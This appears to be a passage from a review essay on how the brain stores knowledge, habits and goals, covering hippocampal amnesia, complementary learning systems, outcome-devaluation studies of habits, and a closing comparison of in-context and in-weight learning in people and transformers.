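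H.M. could also learn slowly. Over three days he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, although he remembered nothing of the practice sessions. Five years after the operation he moved to a new house, and eight years later he could draw an accurate plan of its rooms. This may be because he had walked through them thousands of times, or because some of the tissue next to his hippocampus had survived.

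The operation removed more than the hippocampus, including the amygdala, a neighbouring structure involved in emotion. But another woman in Scoville and Milner's series had a memory score of 125 after an operation that removed the amygdala and spared the hippocampal region. Researchers usually refer to the hippocampus and the cortex around it as the *hippocampal system*, because damage to both is worse than damage to the hippocampus alone.

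### Two lists of words

McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, proposed that every experience changes both the neocortex and the hippocampal system. In the neocortex, it slightly adjusts many of the synapses that process that kind of experience. In the hippocampal system, it makes larger changes, which link the parts of the event into a compressed record. If part of the event comes up again, the hippocampus can fill in the rest and bring the whole pattern back to the neocortex. Each time this happens, the neocortical synapses change a little more, until they can produce the memory without the hippocampus.

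McClelland and colleagues used the failures of artificial neural networks to explain why the brain needs a hippocampus if memories end up in the neocortex anyway.

Psychologists have long studied forgetting with pairs of words. People learn an A–B list, such as "locomotive–dishtowel" and "table–street", until they know it well. They then learn an A–C list, which pairs the same first words with new partners, such as "locomotive–banana" and "table–basket". They forget some of the first list as they learn the second, but can still recall more than half of it once they stop improving on the second.

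In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen gave this task to a network that learned by adjusting its connections to reduce its errors. Some of its input units represented the first word and others indicated which list to answer from, so the network could in principle have kept the lists apart. But it lost almost everything it had learned from the first list before it got any answer from the second list right. McCloskey and Cohen called this *catastrophic interference*.

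Two weights are enough to show how it happens. Suppose a network's output is

*y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

and that after each example it changes its weights by

Δ*wᵢ* = *ε*(*t* − *y*)*xᵢ*

where *t* is the correct answer and *ε* is the size of the learning step. The network has weights (0.5, 0.5), so it correctly answers 1 to the input (1, 1). It then has to learn to answer 0 to the input (1, 0), to which it now answers 0.5. If it sees only this new case, the second weight never changes, because the second input is zero. The first weight falls to 0, leaving (0, 0.5). The new answer is right, but the answer to (1, 1) has dropped from 1 to 0.5.

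The network could have kept the old answer while learning the new one, because the weights (0, 1) give the right answer in both cases. Training on the two cases alternately leads the network to these weights. The table shows its progress with a step size of 0.1, where each round is the new case followed by the old one.

| Rounds | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | Answer to (1, 1), should be 1 | Answer to (1, 0), should be 0 |
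|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The old answer dips to 0.88 and then recovers. This *interleaved* training is slower, since ten showings of the new case alone would have brought its answer down to 0.17 rather than 0.26. But repeating the old case keeps correcting the weights, and the second weight gradually takes over the part of the old answer that the first had supplied.

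### Small steps and shared weights

McClelland and colleagues saw the same trade-off in a network trained on facts about plants and animals, such as that a robin is a bird and can fly. They went through the whole set of facts 500 times in small steps, then taught the network that penguins are birds that swim and cannot fly. When they repeated the penguin facts on their own, the network learned them quickly but began to treat all animals, and to some extent plants, as swimmers that could not fly. When they mixed the penguin facts with the others, the network learned them much more slowly, but this hardly affected what it had learned before.

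The shared weights that cause this damage also let the network generalize. After training, robins and canaries produced similar patterns of activity inside it. When the researchers taught it only that a sparrow is a bird, mixing this fact in with the rest, it gave the sparrow a similar pattern. It then answered correctly about what sparrows have and can do wherever robins and canaries agree, although it had never been trained on those facts. A network with separate weights for each animal would have avoided the damage from learning about the penguin, but it could not have applied what it learned about robins to sparrows.

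Small steps also matter when no single experience is a reliable guide. Suppose a child estimates that the proportion of friendly dogs is 0.95, then meets a dog that snaps. If the estimate moves halfway towards each new case, it falls to about 0.48. If it moves a fiftieth of the way, it falls to 0.93, which is closer to the truth. A learner that takes small steps needs many cases because it averages over them.

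McClelland and colleagues expected the problem to affect any system that learns by adjusting shared connections, including the brain. Their example from real brains was a report by Michael Merzenich that highly repetitive hand movements caused cells in the sensory cortex to lose their distinct responses and people to lose control of the hand, and that varied practice restored this control. But the report was a personal communication about movement, and their argument rests mainly on the networks.

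### Codes that do not overlap

A child who meets a lion at a watering hole should not need a second visit to learn to avoid the place. Learning this at once takes a large step, and the arithmetic above shows when a large step is safe. When a network corrects its answer to one input, its answer to another input changes by

*ε*(*t* − *y*)(*x* · *x*′)

where *x* · *x*′ multiplies the two inputs entry by entry and adds up the results. For (1, 0) and (1, 1) this product is 1, so the whole correction spills over. If the two inputs share no active units, the product is zero, and the network can take as large a step as it likes without disturbing the old answer. A fast learner therefore needs codes that overlap as little as possible.

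The hippocampus seems to use *pattern separation*, which turns similar inputs into less similar ones. *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016) illustrates this with five input units and ten pair units, one for each possible pair of inputs. A pair unit responds only when both of its inputs are active. If one event activates inputs A, B and C, and another activates A, B and D, the events share two of their three active inputs. The first event activates the pair units AB, AC and BC, and the second activates AB, AD and BD, so the events share only one of their three active pair units. Units that required three or more inputs together would separate the events further.

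Codes also overlap less if few cells are active at once. Two random patterns that each use 1 per cent of the cells will share about 1 per cent of their active cells on average. Kumaran and colleagues estimate that about 0.5 to 1 per cent of cells are active in the dentate gyrus, the first stage of the main route through the hippocampus, and about 2.5 per cent in CA3, the next stage. The share is 7 to 10 per cent in the entorhinal cortex, which supplies both. Animals with damage to the dentate gyrus have trouble learning to behave differently in two very similar places, but not in two clearly different ones, as one would expect if the dentate gyrus separates similar events.

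The hippocampus also has to recall a whole event from part of it. CA3 cells connect to one another, and the connections strengthen among cells that are active during the same event, so the sight of the watering hole can reactivate the cells that stand for the lion. This process, called *pattern completion*, works against separation, because a new event that resembles an old one might bring the old one back. In simulations, CA3 completes the old pattern when the overlap between the events is moderate or high and starts a new one when it is low.

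### Replay and consolidation

A hippocampus with such codes can learn quickly, but it generalises poorly and has limited capacity. According to McClelland and colleagues, it also trains the neocortex by reactivating its records while the person rests, sleeps or thinks back. The neocortex then processes a new event many times, mixed with other experiences, just as the small network is trained on the new case between repetitions of the old one.

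Recordings from rats give good evidence that the hippocampus reactivates recent events. Each *place cell* in the hippocampus fires when the rat is in a particular spot. While the rat rests or sleeps, these cells also fire together in brief bursts called sharp-wave ripples. In 1994 Wilson and McNaughton recorded 50 to 100 hippocampal cells at once and found that cells that had fired together while a rat explored a place tended to fire together again when it slept afterwards, but had not done so in the sleep before. Later work showed that during this reactivation, place cells fire in the order of the rat's route, about 20 times faster than when the rat travelled it. Cells for two places that the rat passed a second apart then fire only 50 milliseconds apart, which is close enough for synapses to link them, and a single night allows many repetitions.

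Activity in the neocortex is coordinated with this *replay*, and several groups have found that rats consolidate memories poorly when experimenters disrupt the ripples. This is evidence that the ripples contribute to consolidation, although disrupting a ripple may do more than cancel the replay inside it.

Experiments that varied the timing of hippocampal damage provide evidence that memories come to depend less on the hippocampus over time. Kim and Fanselow gave rats shocks in a cage and damaged their hippocampal systems at various times afterwards. Rats damaged within a day showed no more fear of the cage than expected by chance, while rats damaged weeks later showed much more. Zola-Morgan and Squire trained monkeys to choose between pairs of objects and then surgically damaged their hippocampal systems. The monkeys lost much of what they had learned two to four weeks before surgery, but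 little of what they had learned earlier.

The animals with hippocampal damage remembered older material better than newer material, so the memory trace outside the hippocampus must have grown stronger over time. If each event had left a fast-fading trace in the hippocampus and a slow-fading one in the neocortex, with no exchange between them, the damage would have left only the cortical trace, and older memories would have been weaker than newer ones.

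In people the process seems to take far longer, 15 years or more in some severe cases of amnesia. McClelland and colleagues treated this slowness as useful, since absorbing each day's events into the neocortex overnight would damage the knowledge already stored there.

### Facts that fit what one already knows

In 2007 Tse and colleagues reported that rats could consolidate a new memory within two days. The rats searched for food buried in an arena 1.6 metres across. Each of six flavours, given to them in a start box, indicated a different food location. The rats needed several weeks to learn these six flavour–place pairs. Tse and colleagues then introduced two new flavours at two new places, and the rats learned each pair from a single exposure. When the researchers removed the hippocampus 48 hours later, the rats still remembered the new pairs. Rats given new pairs in an unfamiliar arena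 learned more slowly.

Tse and colleagues concluded that the rats had built a *schema*, a body of organised knowledge into which new facts fit. In a later experiment, the same group found that genes linked to synaptic change were more active in the rats' neocortex 80 minutes after they met new pairs in the familiar arena than after they met new pairs in an unfamiliar one. A schema may consist partly of general rules for the task. In *Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into schema*, rats learned six flavours and six goal locations on a maze over 30 days. Their accuracy rose from 18 to 56 per cent in the first ten days, largely because they stopped visiting places that could not hold the food, such as those they had already tried on that trial.

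This appears to contradict the 1995 theory, in which the neocortex must learn slowly. Kumaran and colleagues point out that the penguin in the original simulations contradicted what the network had learned about birds, and that those simulations never tested a fact consistent with that learning. When McClelland later trained the same kind of network on a new bird that could fly, it learned quickly without damaging its other knowledge. A bird that swam and could not fly still required slow, interleaved training.

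A network with two weights in a row shows why speed can depend on what the network already knows. If the output is *y* = *b* *a* *x*, the learning rule changes the first weight by

Δ*a* = *ε*(*t* − *y*)*b* *x*

so the size of the change depends on the second weight, *b*. If earlier learning has raised *b* from 0.1 to 1, the same error moves *a* ten times as far, with no change in *ε*. Earlier learning has in effect built a channel through which a new fact that fits can travel. A fact that does not fit has no such channel, and any large change made to accommodate it would disturb other facts.

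Kumaran and colleagues therefore changed the theory so that neocortical learning is slow for information that conflicts with existing knowledge but can be fast for information that agrees with it. However, the experiment does not show that the neocortex can learn from one exposure by itself. Rats without a hippocampus could not learn the new pairs, and in 48 hours an intact hippocampus could have replayed each new pair many times. Some researchers have reported that people with extensive hippocampal damage can learn a new word after a few exposures if they can infer its meaning, but others have had difficulty replicating this.

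### Two speeds inside the hippocampus

The original theory also oversimplified the role of the hippocampus by leaving generalisation to the neocortex. The hippocampus helps people make some generalisations soon after learning. For example, after seeing A paired with B, and later B paired with C, people can judge whether A and C belong together.

In 2017 Schapiro and colleagues offered an explanation based on the anatomy of the hippocampus. Information from the entorhinal cortex reaches CA1, the output stage, both directly and through the dentate gyrus and CA3. They simulated both routes in a network and gave it sequences in which some items regularly followed others. The longer route stored individual episodes in separate codes, while the direct route, which learned more slowly and let codes overlap, picked up the regularities. The hippocampus may therefore contain a smaller version of the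 division between fast learning in the hippocampus and slow learning in the neocortex.

Kumaran and colleagues prefer a model in which the hippocampus keeps AB and BC as separate records and joins them during recall. Seeing A and C together partly revives both records. Both contain B, so B becomes active and strengthens the records further, until the network settles on all three items. The available evidence is not enough to choose between the two explanations, and both may be right in different tasks. In the older theory, McClelland and colleagues had already suggested that the cortex around the hippocampus might learn at an intermediate rate, which would explain why damage confined to the hippocampus causes milder amnesia.

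### Memories that stay behind

Steinvorth, Levine and Corkin (2005), in *Medial temporal lobe structures are needed to re-experience remote autobiographical memories*, tested how fully H.M. and another amnesic patient could relive particular events. Both were severely impaired for all periods of their lives, though their general knowledge from before the damage was relatively spared. If consolidation simply copied memories from the hippocampus to neocortex, sufficiently old events would have survived the damage. H.M.'s childhood memories had seemed normal in 1955, but a person can know that the family used to go on holiday without being able to relive a single day of one, and a conversation about boyhood may not reveal the difference.

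Damage to other regions complicates such findings. In *Network-wide abnormalities explain memory variability in hippocampal amnesia*, patients also had trouble recalling events from the distant past, though they still knew the facts of their own lives. But shrinkage of the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, statistically accounted for the whole effect of hippocampal shrinkage on these old memories. So it is uncertain how much of the deficit comes from damage to the hippocampus itself.

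Several theories hold that the hippocampus permanently keeps the details of events, or the link between an event and its context, while the neocortex gains a more general version. *To update or to create* suggests that the back part of the hippocampus may keep supporting fine detail, such as colours and sounds, after the gist is available elsewhere.

Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023), in *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems*, give a reason why only part of a memory should move from the hippocampus to the neocortex. In their model, a "teacher" stands for the world, a "student" for the neocortex and a "notebook" for the hippocampus. The teacher turns each pattern of 100 inputs into an output, sometimes with random noise added. The notebook stores 100 such examples after one exposure each and replays them to the student, which adjusts its 100 weights to reproduce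 the outputs.

With no noise, more replay always helped the student, both with the stored examples and with new ones. When the teacher's signal had four times the variance of its noise, replay helped only up to a point. After that, the student kept improving on the stored examples but got worse on new ones, because it was learning the noise. When the noise was much stronger than the signal, any replay could make the student's predictions worse. Sun and colleagues propose that the brain stops consolidating an experience when more consolidation would harm generalisation, and leaves the rest in the hippocampus.

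They illustrate this with a girl who spends a day at a lake with her father. Strawberries reliably taste sweet, so that relationship should pass into her neocortex. Her father's shirt matched the strawberries by coincidence, and she can remember this only as part of that day, with the help of the hippocampus. Arbitrary facts, such as Paris being the capital of France, can still move to the neocortex if they are reliable. On this theory, damage to the hippocampus should spare old memories of predictable things and erase unpredictable ones whatever their age. This might explain why some studies of amnesia find that older memories survive better and others do not.

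Sun and colleagues accept that this explanation depends on assumptions about how predictable the material in each past experiment was, and nobody yet knows how to measure that predictability. They also doubt that the brain estimates predictability precisely. It may use a rough guide such as frequency, in which case false information that is repeated often would consolidate better than true information that is rarely encountered.

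### Reward, future use and goals

These theories explain how people gain knowledge, such as that penguins swim, but not how they come to want something, such as to see a penguin. The small network learns by comparing its answer with the correct one, and a want has no correct answer in that sense. The theory can still be extended to goals in two ways, one of which has much more evidence than the other.

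Goals may influence which memories the hippocampus replays. Kumaran and colleagues argue that replay need not reflect how often things happen. For example, a child may have met 50 dogs, one of which attacked. If the hippocampus replays the attack ten times as often as each friendly meeting, the attack makes up 10 of every 59 replays, or 17 per cent, compared with 2 per cent of the child's meetings with dogs. Because the neocortex learns from the replays, the child becomes more cautious than the frequency of attacks alone justifies, which may be wise given how much harm a bite can do. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that post-traumatic stress disorder might involve the same process out of control.

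In rodents, hippocampal replay favours routes through places where the animal found a reward. During deep sleep, the hippocampus replays a place just before reward-related cells fire in the ventral striatum. Dopamine, which signals reward among other things, can mark hippocampal memories so that the brain replays them more and keeps them longer. Sun and colleagues nevertheless propose that predictability, not reward or emotion, mainly determines which memories consolidate. The two ideas may be compatible, because an animal could replay rewarded events most often and still stop transferring them to neocortex at different points, depending on how predictable they are.

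These findings concern past reward, but a person's goals also determine what will be useful later. The evidence that sleep favors memories relevant to those goals is mixed. In 2011, Wilhelm and colleagues reported that people who expected a test remembered more after a night's sleep than people who did not expect one, but that expecting a test made no such difference to people who stayed awake. In 2021, Ashton and Cairney found that sleep did not selectively strengthen memories that people expected to need. Researchers can only infer from the positive result that replay had changed, because it shows an effect on what people remembered.

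Replay may also help an animal pursue a goal it already has. Some replayed sequences run ahead of the rat towards places it might go next, and others join parts of different journeys into a shortcut it has never taken. In a T-shaped maze where rats must alternate between left and right turns, some place cells active on the central stem fire differently depending on which way the rat will turn. This activity could reflect the rat's goal, or a memory of the last turn from which the rat works out the next.

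The other way to extend the theory is to treat a goal as something the two systems store. Like an event, an intention to phone the dentist forms once and links an action to an occasion, so the hippocampus is the natural place to store it. Scullin and McDaniel reported in 2010 that people were more likely to carry out an intention after 12 hours that included a night's sleep than after 12 hours awake. This fits the idea that sleep consolidates intentions as it does other memories, but it does not show where the brain stored the intention or whether the hippocampus replayed it.

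For standing goals the evidence is even thinner. Years of similar choices might build a want into the neocortex, much as seeing many birds over the years builds up the concept of a bird. To test this as Kim and Fanselow tested fear of a place, researchers would have to give animals a new aim, damage the hippocampus at different times afterwards and see whether the aim survived separately from the knowledge needed to pursue it. The hungry rats in Tse's arena wanted food throughout and learned where to find it, so the experiment shows consolidation of a map but doesn't test whether a goal can be consolidated.

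H.M. may come closest to showing that momentary and standing goals can be separated. Scoville and Milner described his motivation during the tests as excellent, so he could adopt an aim and pursue it while the task was in front of him. Once he turned to something else, he no longer knew what the previous task had been. Yet decades later he still spoke of having wanted to be a neurosurgeon, and said he hadn't become one because blood might spatter his glasses and cause him to harm the patient. These are clinical observations and anecdotes. H.M. might have forgotten only what the last task was, and he might have remembered his old ambition without still having it.

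The learning-system line has good support for knowledge, since fast and slow learning use different codes and brain damage can impair one while sparing the other. But schemas and the two hippocampal routes make the line less sharp than the 1995 theory implied. The theory also counts against the medium line for any goal that lasts longer than a person can keep it in mind, because both systems store what they learn in synapses.

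## Habits that outlast the goals they served

Keeping a goal for a long time may require lasting changes in synapses, but a lasting change that makes an animal act need not be a stored goal. A driver who has moved house may turn into his old street on the way home. Years of driving that route have left a lasting change in his brain, and that change makes him turn even though he wants to get to his new house.

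### Spoiling the reward

A rat that presses a lever for food may be pressing to get the food, or it may press whenever it sees the lever. The two look alike as long as the food is attractive. Adams and Dickinson developed the *outcome-devaluation test* to tell them apart. A hungry rat learns that pressing a lever brings food pellets. The experimenters then make the pellets unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by letting it eat some and then injecting it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. Finally, they return the lever and count the rat's presses without delivering any pellets.

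If pellets arrived in this last stage, any rat could learn that pressing now brings something nasty, and would soon stop. Without pellets, a rat that presses less must be combining two things it already knows, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are bad. Psychologists call its pressing *goal-directed*. If the rat presses as much as before, they call the pressing a *habit*, a response that the lever or the surroundings trigger regardless of the result's current value.

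Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe the first experiment of this kind, which Adams and Dickinson published in 1981. Some rats repeatedly became ill after eating the pellets, while others had the same pellets and the same illness at separate times. The first group ate fewer pellets and also pressed the lever less in the test, so their pressing was goal-directed.

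Adams reported in 1982 that rats that had earned 100 pellets by pressing a lever pressed less once the pellets had become unattractive, but rats that had earned 500 did not. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, give the usual explanation, which is that two systems compete to control pressing, and each rewarded press strengthens a direct link between seeing the lever and pressing it, until that link alone can produce the press.

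A simple formula helps in reading these tests. Let *h* be the share of a rat's pressing that comes from habit, and *v* the fraction of the food's original value that remains after the experimenters have spoiled it. If the goal-directed part of the pressing shrinks in proportion to the value, then

share of pressing that survives = *h* + (1 − *h*)*v*

Suppose a rat presses half as often after an attempt to devalue the food. It may be half habitual and not want the food at all (*h* = 0.5, *v* = 0), or it may have no habit and want the food half as much as before (*h* = 0, *v* = 0.5). Both cases produce the same number of presses, so a test of habit depends on evidence that the food has lost its value.

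### Two parts of the striatum

Brain damage can separate the two kinds of control. In *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004) damaged the dorsolateral striatum in some rats and gave others a sham operation. This region is the upper outer part of the striatum, a large structure beneath the cortex that helps select actions. All the rats learned to press a lever for sucrose on an interval schedule, which tends to produce habits.

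On such a schedule, sucrose becomes available after a varying interval, and the next press delivers it. If the interval averages 10 seconds and a rat presses at random about once a second, it gets a reward about every 11 seconds, or 5.5 a minute. If it presses twice as fast, it gets one about every 10.5 seconds, or 5.7 a minute. Because pressing faster brings so little extra sucrose, the rat has little experience of its effort making a difference, which may be why these schedules encourage habits.

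Yin and colleagues then paired sucrose with illness, and the rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum and the sham-operated rats cut their drinking of it by a similar amount. In the test without sucrose, the rats with dorsolateral damage pressed the lever less, but the sham-operated rats did not. The sham-operated rats therefore kept pressing for sucrose even though they had become averse to it. In a second experiment, rats with damage to the neighbouring dorsomedial striatum also failed to reduce their pressing, so the effect of dorsolateral damage does not follow from just any damage to the striatum.

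The dorsomedial striatum seems to matter for goal-directed control. *The role of the dorsomedial striatum in instrumental conditioning* reports that damage to the rear of this region before training left rats' pressing insensitive both to devaluation of the food and to a change that made pressing irrelevant to getting it. A rat can thus lose its habits and keep its goal-directed actions, or the reverse. Lesions show that a region is necessary, but not that it stores the habit or the goal. A lesion made before training may also have impaired learning itself.

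### Tasting the change

A rat may keep pressing a lever for spoiled food without having formed a habit, because it has not yet found out that the food is spoiled. In 1991 Balleine and Dickinson trained thirsty rats to press a lever for sucrose in a single session and made them ill straight afterwards. Only the rats that tasted sucrose again before the test pressed less. The illness had apparently primed the rats to find sucrose disgusting, but this did not affect their pressing until they had experienced the disgust. Balleine and Dickinson call learning from this experience *incentive learning*.

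A change in hunger or thirst may not change how hard rats work for a food or drink until they have consumed it in that state. *Animal emotion* describes a 1992 experiment by Balleine in which well-fed rats learned to press for an unfamiliar food. When they became hungry, they pressed more than rats that were still full only if they had already eaten the food while hungry. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* reports the same pattern with thirst. Hungry rats learned one action for pellets and another for a sugar solution. When made thirsty instead, they worked harder for the solution only if they had drunk it while thirsty. Rats that learn to press when hungry also do not immediately slow down when they are full.

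Rescorla challenged the idea that this step is always necessary. In experiments he published in the 1990s, hungry rats could press a lever or pull a chain, and one action earned pellets while the other earned sucrose. After one of the foods was paired with illness a single time, the rats performed the action for that food less, without having tasted it again. Balleine and colleagues noticed that the action was the last step before the food in Rescorla's apparatus, whereas in their own early experiments the rats pressed the lever and then pushed open a panel to reach the sucrose.

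An experiment tested this with 16 thirsty rats. Half had to pull a chain and then press a lever, and the other half had to do the same actions in the reverse order. After one session with sucrose as the reward, eight rats became ill at once and the other eight became ill six hours later, too late to associate the illness with the sucrose. The next day, with no sucrose available, the rats that had become ill at once performed the second action less often than the others but the first just as often.

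In a further experiment, another 16 rats became ill immediately after the sucrose session. The next day, half received 30 small servings of sucrose with the lever and chain removed, and the other half received water. In the test a day later, the sucrose group performed the first action less than the water group, and both groups performed the second action equally rarely. Once sucrose was available again, both groups soon gave up both actions, so the taste session had not simply strengthened the aversion.

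Balleine and colleagues suggest that two processes drive the rat's actions. For the action closest to the reward, the sight of the lever or chain may excite the rat because it is associated with sucrose, and illness removes this excitement directly. For the earlier action, the rat depends on a value it has learned by consuming the sucrose. Alternatively, they say, the earlier action may be linked to less prominent features of the sucrose, which become unpleasant only when the rat tastes them again together with the others.

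### Where the want is

These experiments suggest that hunger alone does not make a rat want a particular food enough to work for it. The rat must also have learned what that food is like when it is hungry. It has to learn this separately for each food and each bodily state, by eating or drinking.

| | Value when full | Value when hungry |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar pellets, eaten in both states | Low | High |
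| New food, eaten only when full | Low | No entry yet |

In Goldman's terms, a full rat that has eaten the pellets while hungry has a standing want for them. On this picture, the want combines at least the rat's memory of what pressing leads to, its memory of what the food is worth in each bodily state, and its current bodily state. Changing any of these changes whether the rat presses for the food, so the want has no single location. The rat has no stored worth for the new food, however hungry it becomes.

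*Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making*, a study of mice, links the updating of these values to the orbital frontal cortex, the part of the prefrontal cortex above the eyes. But an area can be needed to write a value without storing it, so this doesn't settle where the record is. The rat experiments do show that the record forms quickly and lasts. One session of tasting sucrose changed what the rats did the next day, and facilitation and augmentation don't last nearly that long. The evidence covers only food and drink over a day or so, not an ambition that someone keeps for 20 years.

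Incentive learning also complicates the habit test. If a rat has not tasted the spoiled food, the *v* that guides its pressing is still 1, so the pressing will look habitual even if it is goal-directed.

### Trying to give people habits

The effect of long training has been hard to reproduce in people. In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for two snacks, M&Ms and corn chips, while a picture on the screen showed which one was available. Sixteen trained for one day and 15 for three. They then ate one snack until they no longer found it pleasant. In the test, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, but the three-day group kept pressing.

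De Wit and colleagues tried five times between 2011 and 2016 to produce habits by long training, and failed each time. In the first two attempts, people pressed a foot pedal to avoid an unpleasant shock or noise. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist or removed one earpiece, so that one of the responses no longer served a purpose. In the third, people earned coins and then learned that some of them now lost them points. The last two attempts repeated the snack experiment in New York and Amsterdam.

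| What people worked for | People | Short training | Long training | Bayes factor against an effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding shocks | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal | 1.77 |
| Avoiding noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal | 0.71 |
| Coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal | 4.04 |
| Snacks, New York | 64 | About 1,900 presses | About 8,600 presses | 3.96 |
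| Snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | About 2,100 presses | About 11,400 presses | 3.71 |

The two avoidance experiments are inconclusive about whether longer training makes behaviour more habitual. The noise experiment gives slight evidence for an effect, but the people with the most training in it adjusted at least as well as those with 48 trials, contrary to what habit theory predicts. The other three experiments give moderate evidence against an effect. People in the avoidance experiments cut their responses by 74 and 79 per cent when the shock or noise was no longer a threat, and hardly changed them when it still was. In Amsterdam, the three-day group more often reported pressing without having to consciously remember to, although their behaviour was no less flexible.

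De Wit and colleagues do not conclude that people lack habits. People in every experiment still made some useless responses, especially for the snacks. Training may also have been too short, since new habits in one diary study took 66 days on average to form, and anywhere from 18 to 254. People in the new snack experiments were told every day that they could stop pressing if they did not want the food. Tricomi's participants were told this only on the first day, so the one-day group took the test the same day and the three-day group took it two days later. That difference in delay alone might explain Tricomi's result.

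Two later attempts to repeat the snack experiment, by Pool and colleagues at several laboratories and by Gera and colleagues in 2023, also found that more training had no effect. But both groups noticed that most people in both training conditions kept pressing for the snack after eating their fill of it. They proposed that the task produces habits within a day, so *h* in the formula is already high and more training cannot raise it.

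In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that *v* was high instead. People who are full know they will be hungry later, and they don't have to eat what they win. Sated smokers in an earlier study kept working for cigarettes, apparently to smoke them later. The team therefore replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars that earned real money, then announced a crisis in which one of the two would lose money. Of the 107 people they analysed, 55 had trained for one day and 52 for three.

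Training again made no significant difference to how much people adjusted (*P* = 0.166). A statistical procedure sorted them into 71 who adjusted strongly and 36 who adjusted less. The strong adjusters made up 77 per cent of the three-day group and 56 per cent of the one-day group, the reverse of what habit theory predicts. People who still rated the spoiled reward as fairly pleasant were more likely to keep pressing for it (a correlation of 0.32). In the data from Pool and from Gera, people whose liking for the snack had fallen less also adjusted less (correlations of 0.20 and 0.28).

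These correlations are too weak to explain all the persistent pressing, and the study had no comparison group that ate snacks, so switching the reward from food to money may have had other effects. The study still casts doubt on the claim that habits form in one day. Its sorting procedure even classed some people who never pressed for the spoiled reward as weak adjusters, because they had hardly pressed during training either.

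Habits do appear in people who have to answer quickly. Hardwick and colleagues taught people which of four responses went with each of four pictures, in one session or over four days, and then changed the right response for two of the pictures. People with more training made the old response by mistake more often, but only when they had very little time to prepare. Luque and colleagues likewise found that long training slowed correct responses to outcomes that had lost their value, but only under time pressure. The old response was evidently still stored, even though people showed no sign of it when they had more time.

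The snack experiments may have failed because people could press at their own pace, which gave them time to overrule a habit. Du and Haith (2025) add that choosing which response to make becomes habitual more readily than starting a response, and the snack test only requires people to hold back.

### A stored response without a stored goal

*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* defines a goal as an internal representation of an outcome that an animal currently pursues because of its value. A habit in the strict sense includes no such representation. It links a situation to a movement, and the outcome that once strengthened the link no longer helps produce the movement. On the most widely held theory of desire, too, an overtrained rat's lever pressing does not by itself amount to wanting the pellets, because the rat is disposed only to press and not to do whatever else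 might bring them.

A stored goal and a stored response therefore lead to different behavior when circumstances change. If the cook decides to cut down on salt, her hand may still go to the salt jar when the soup boils. Moving the jar to another shelf would defeat the habit, but if she wanted more salt, she would look for it. In a field experiment that de Wit and colleagues describe, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate it there even when it was stale, but the habit did not predict how much stale popcorn people ate in a meeting room. If they had been acting on a standing want for popcorn, the habit should have predicted how much they ate in the meeting room too.

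An artificial agent can show the same split. In *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, simulated agents learned to go to one of two exits, and the researchers then changed their goal input to the other exit. Agents trained for 40,000 or 80,000 steps switched to the new exit, while those trained for up to 320,000 steps were more likely to keep going to the old one, even though they had also received the new goal.

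The distinction is harder to apply to ordinary life, where a single act often comes from both a habit and a goal. A person may walk to work by habit and still turn back on hearing that the office is closed. A habit can also serve a standing goal for years, as daily piano practice may serve an ambition to play well. The habit is then part of how the person pursues the goal, but its persistence is no evidence that the goal remains, because someone can lose the ambition and keep practicing every evening.

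Habits count against using the medium line or the duration line to identify standing goals, because a response can stay stored in synapses after the animal has stopped wanting the outcome. Incentive learning also weakens the learning-system line, because rats can learn a lasting value for a food in one session, while habits usually take long repetition.

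## Learning from context and learning in weights, in people and in transformers

Like the rats, language models learn quickly from their context and slowly in their weights. Researchers have recently compared people and transformers on the same tasks to see whether the same conditions favour each kind of learning in both. The tasks involve simple rules and labels for pictures, not goals.

### Pictures in a ring

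In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) tested 530 people and many small transformers on a task in which seven pictures and seven digits alternate around a ring, with another picture in the middle. During training, the ring contains a copy of the middle picture, and the right answer is the digit three steps clockwise from that copy. Learners are not told this rule, but they get feedback after every answer. They can either work out the rule, which gives the answer for any picture, or memorise which digit goes with each picture.

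The researchers varied how often each picture came up in the middle, so that the *k*-th most common picture appeared with frequency proportional to 1/*k*^α. With α = 0, each of the 150 training trials had a different picture. With α = 2, the most common picture appeared 92 times and the second most common 23 times. With α = 4, the most common appeared 139 times. Two tests without feedback followed. One used new pictures, so only the rule could help. In the other, a familiar picture appeared in the middle but not in the ring, so only memory could help.

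| Test | People, α = 0 | People, α = 4 | Transformers, α = 0 | Transformers, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pictures, rule needed | 86% | 17% | Near 100% | About 10% |
| Familiar pictures, memory needed | 7% | 97% | About 10% | Near 100% |

Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. People and transformers both switched from the rule to memory at around α = 1. When the ring pointed to one digit and memory to another, both mostly followed the ring if they had trained on varied pictures and memory if they had trained on repeated ones. A preregistered replication with 120 new people gave the same pattern.

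Hardly any learner did well on both tests under these conditions. When training mixed the two kinds of trial half and half, 17 of 50 people and 31 of 50 transformers did well on both.

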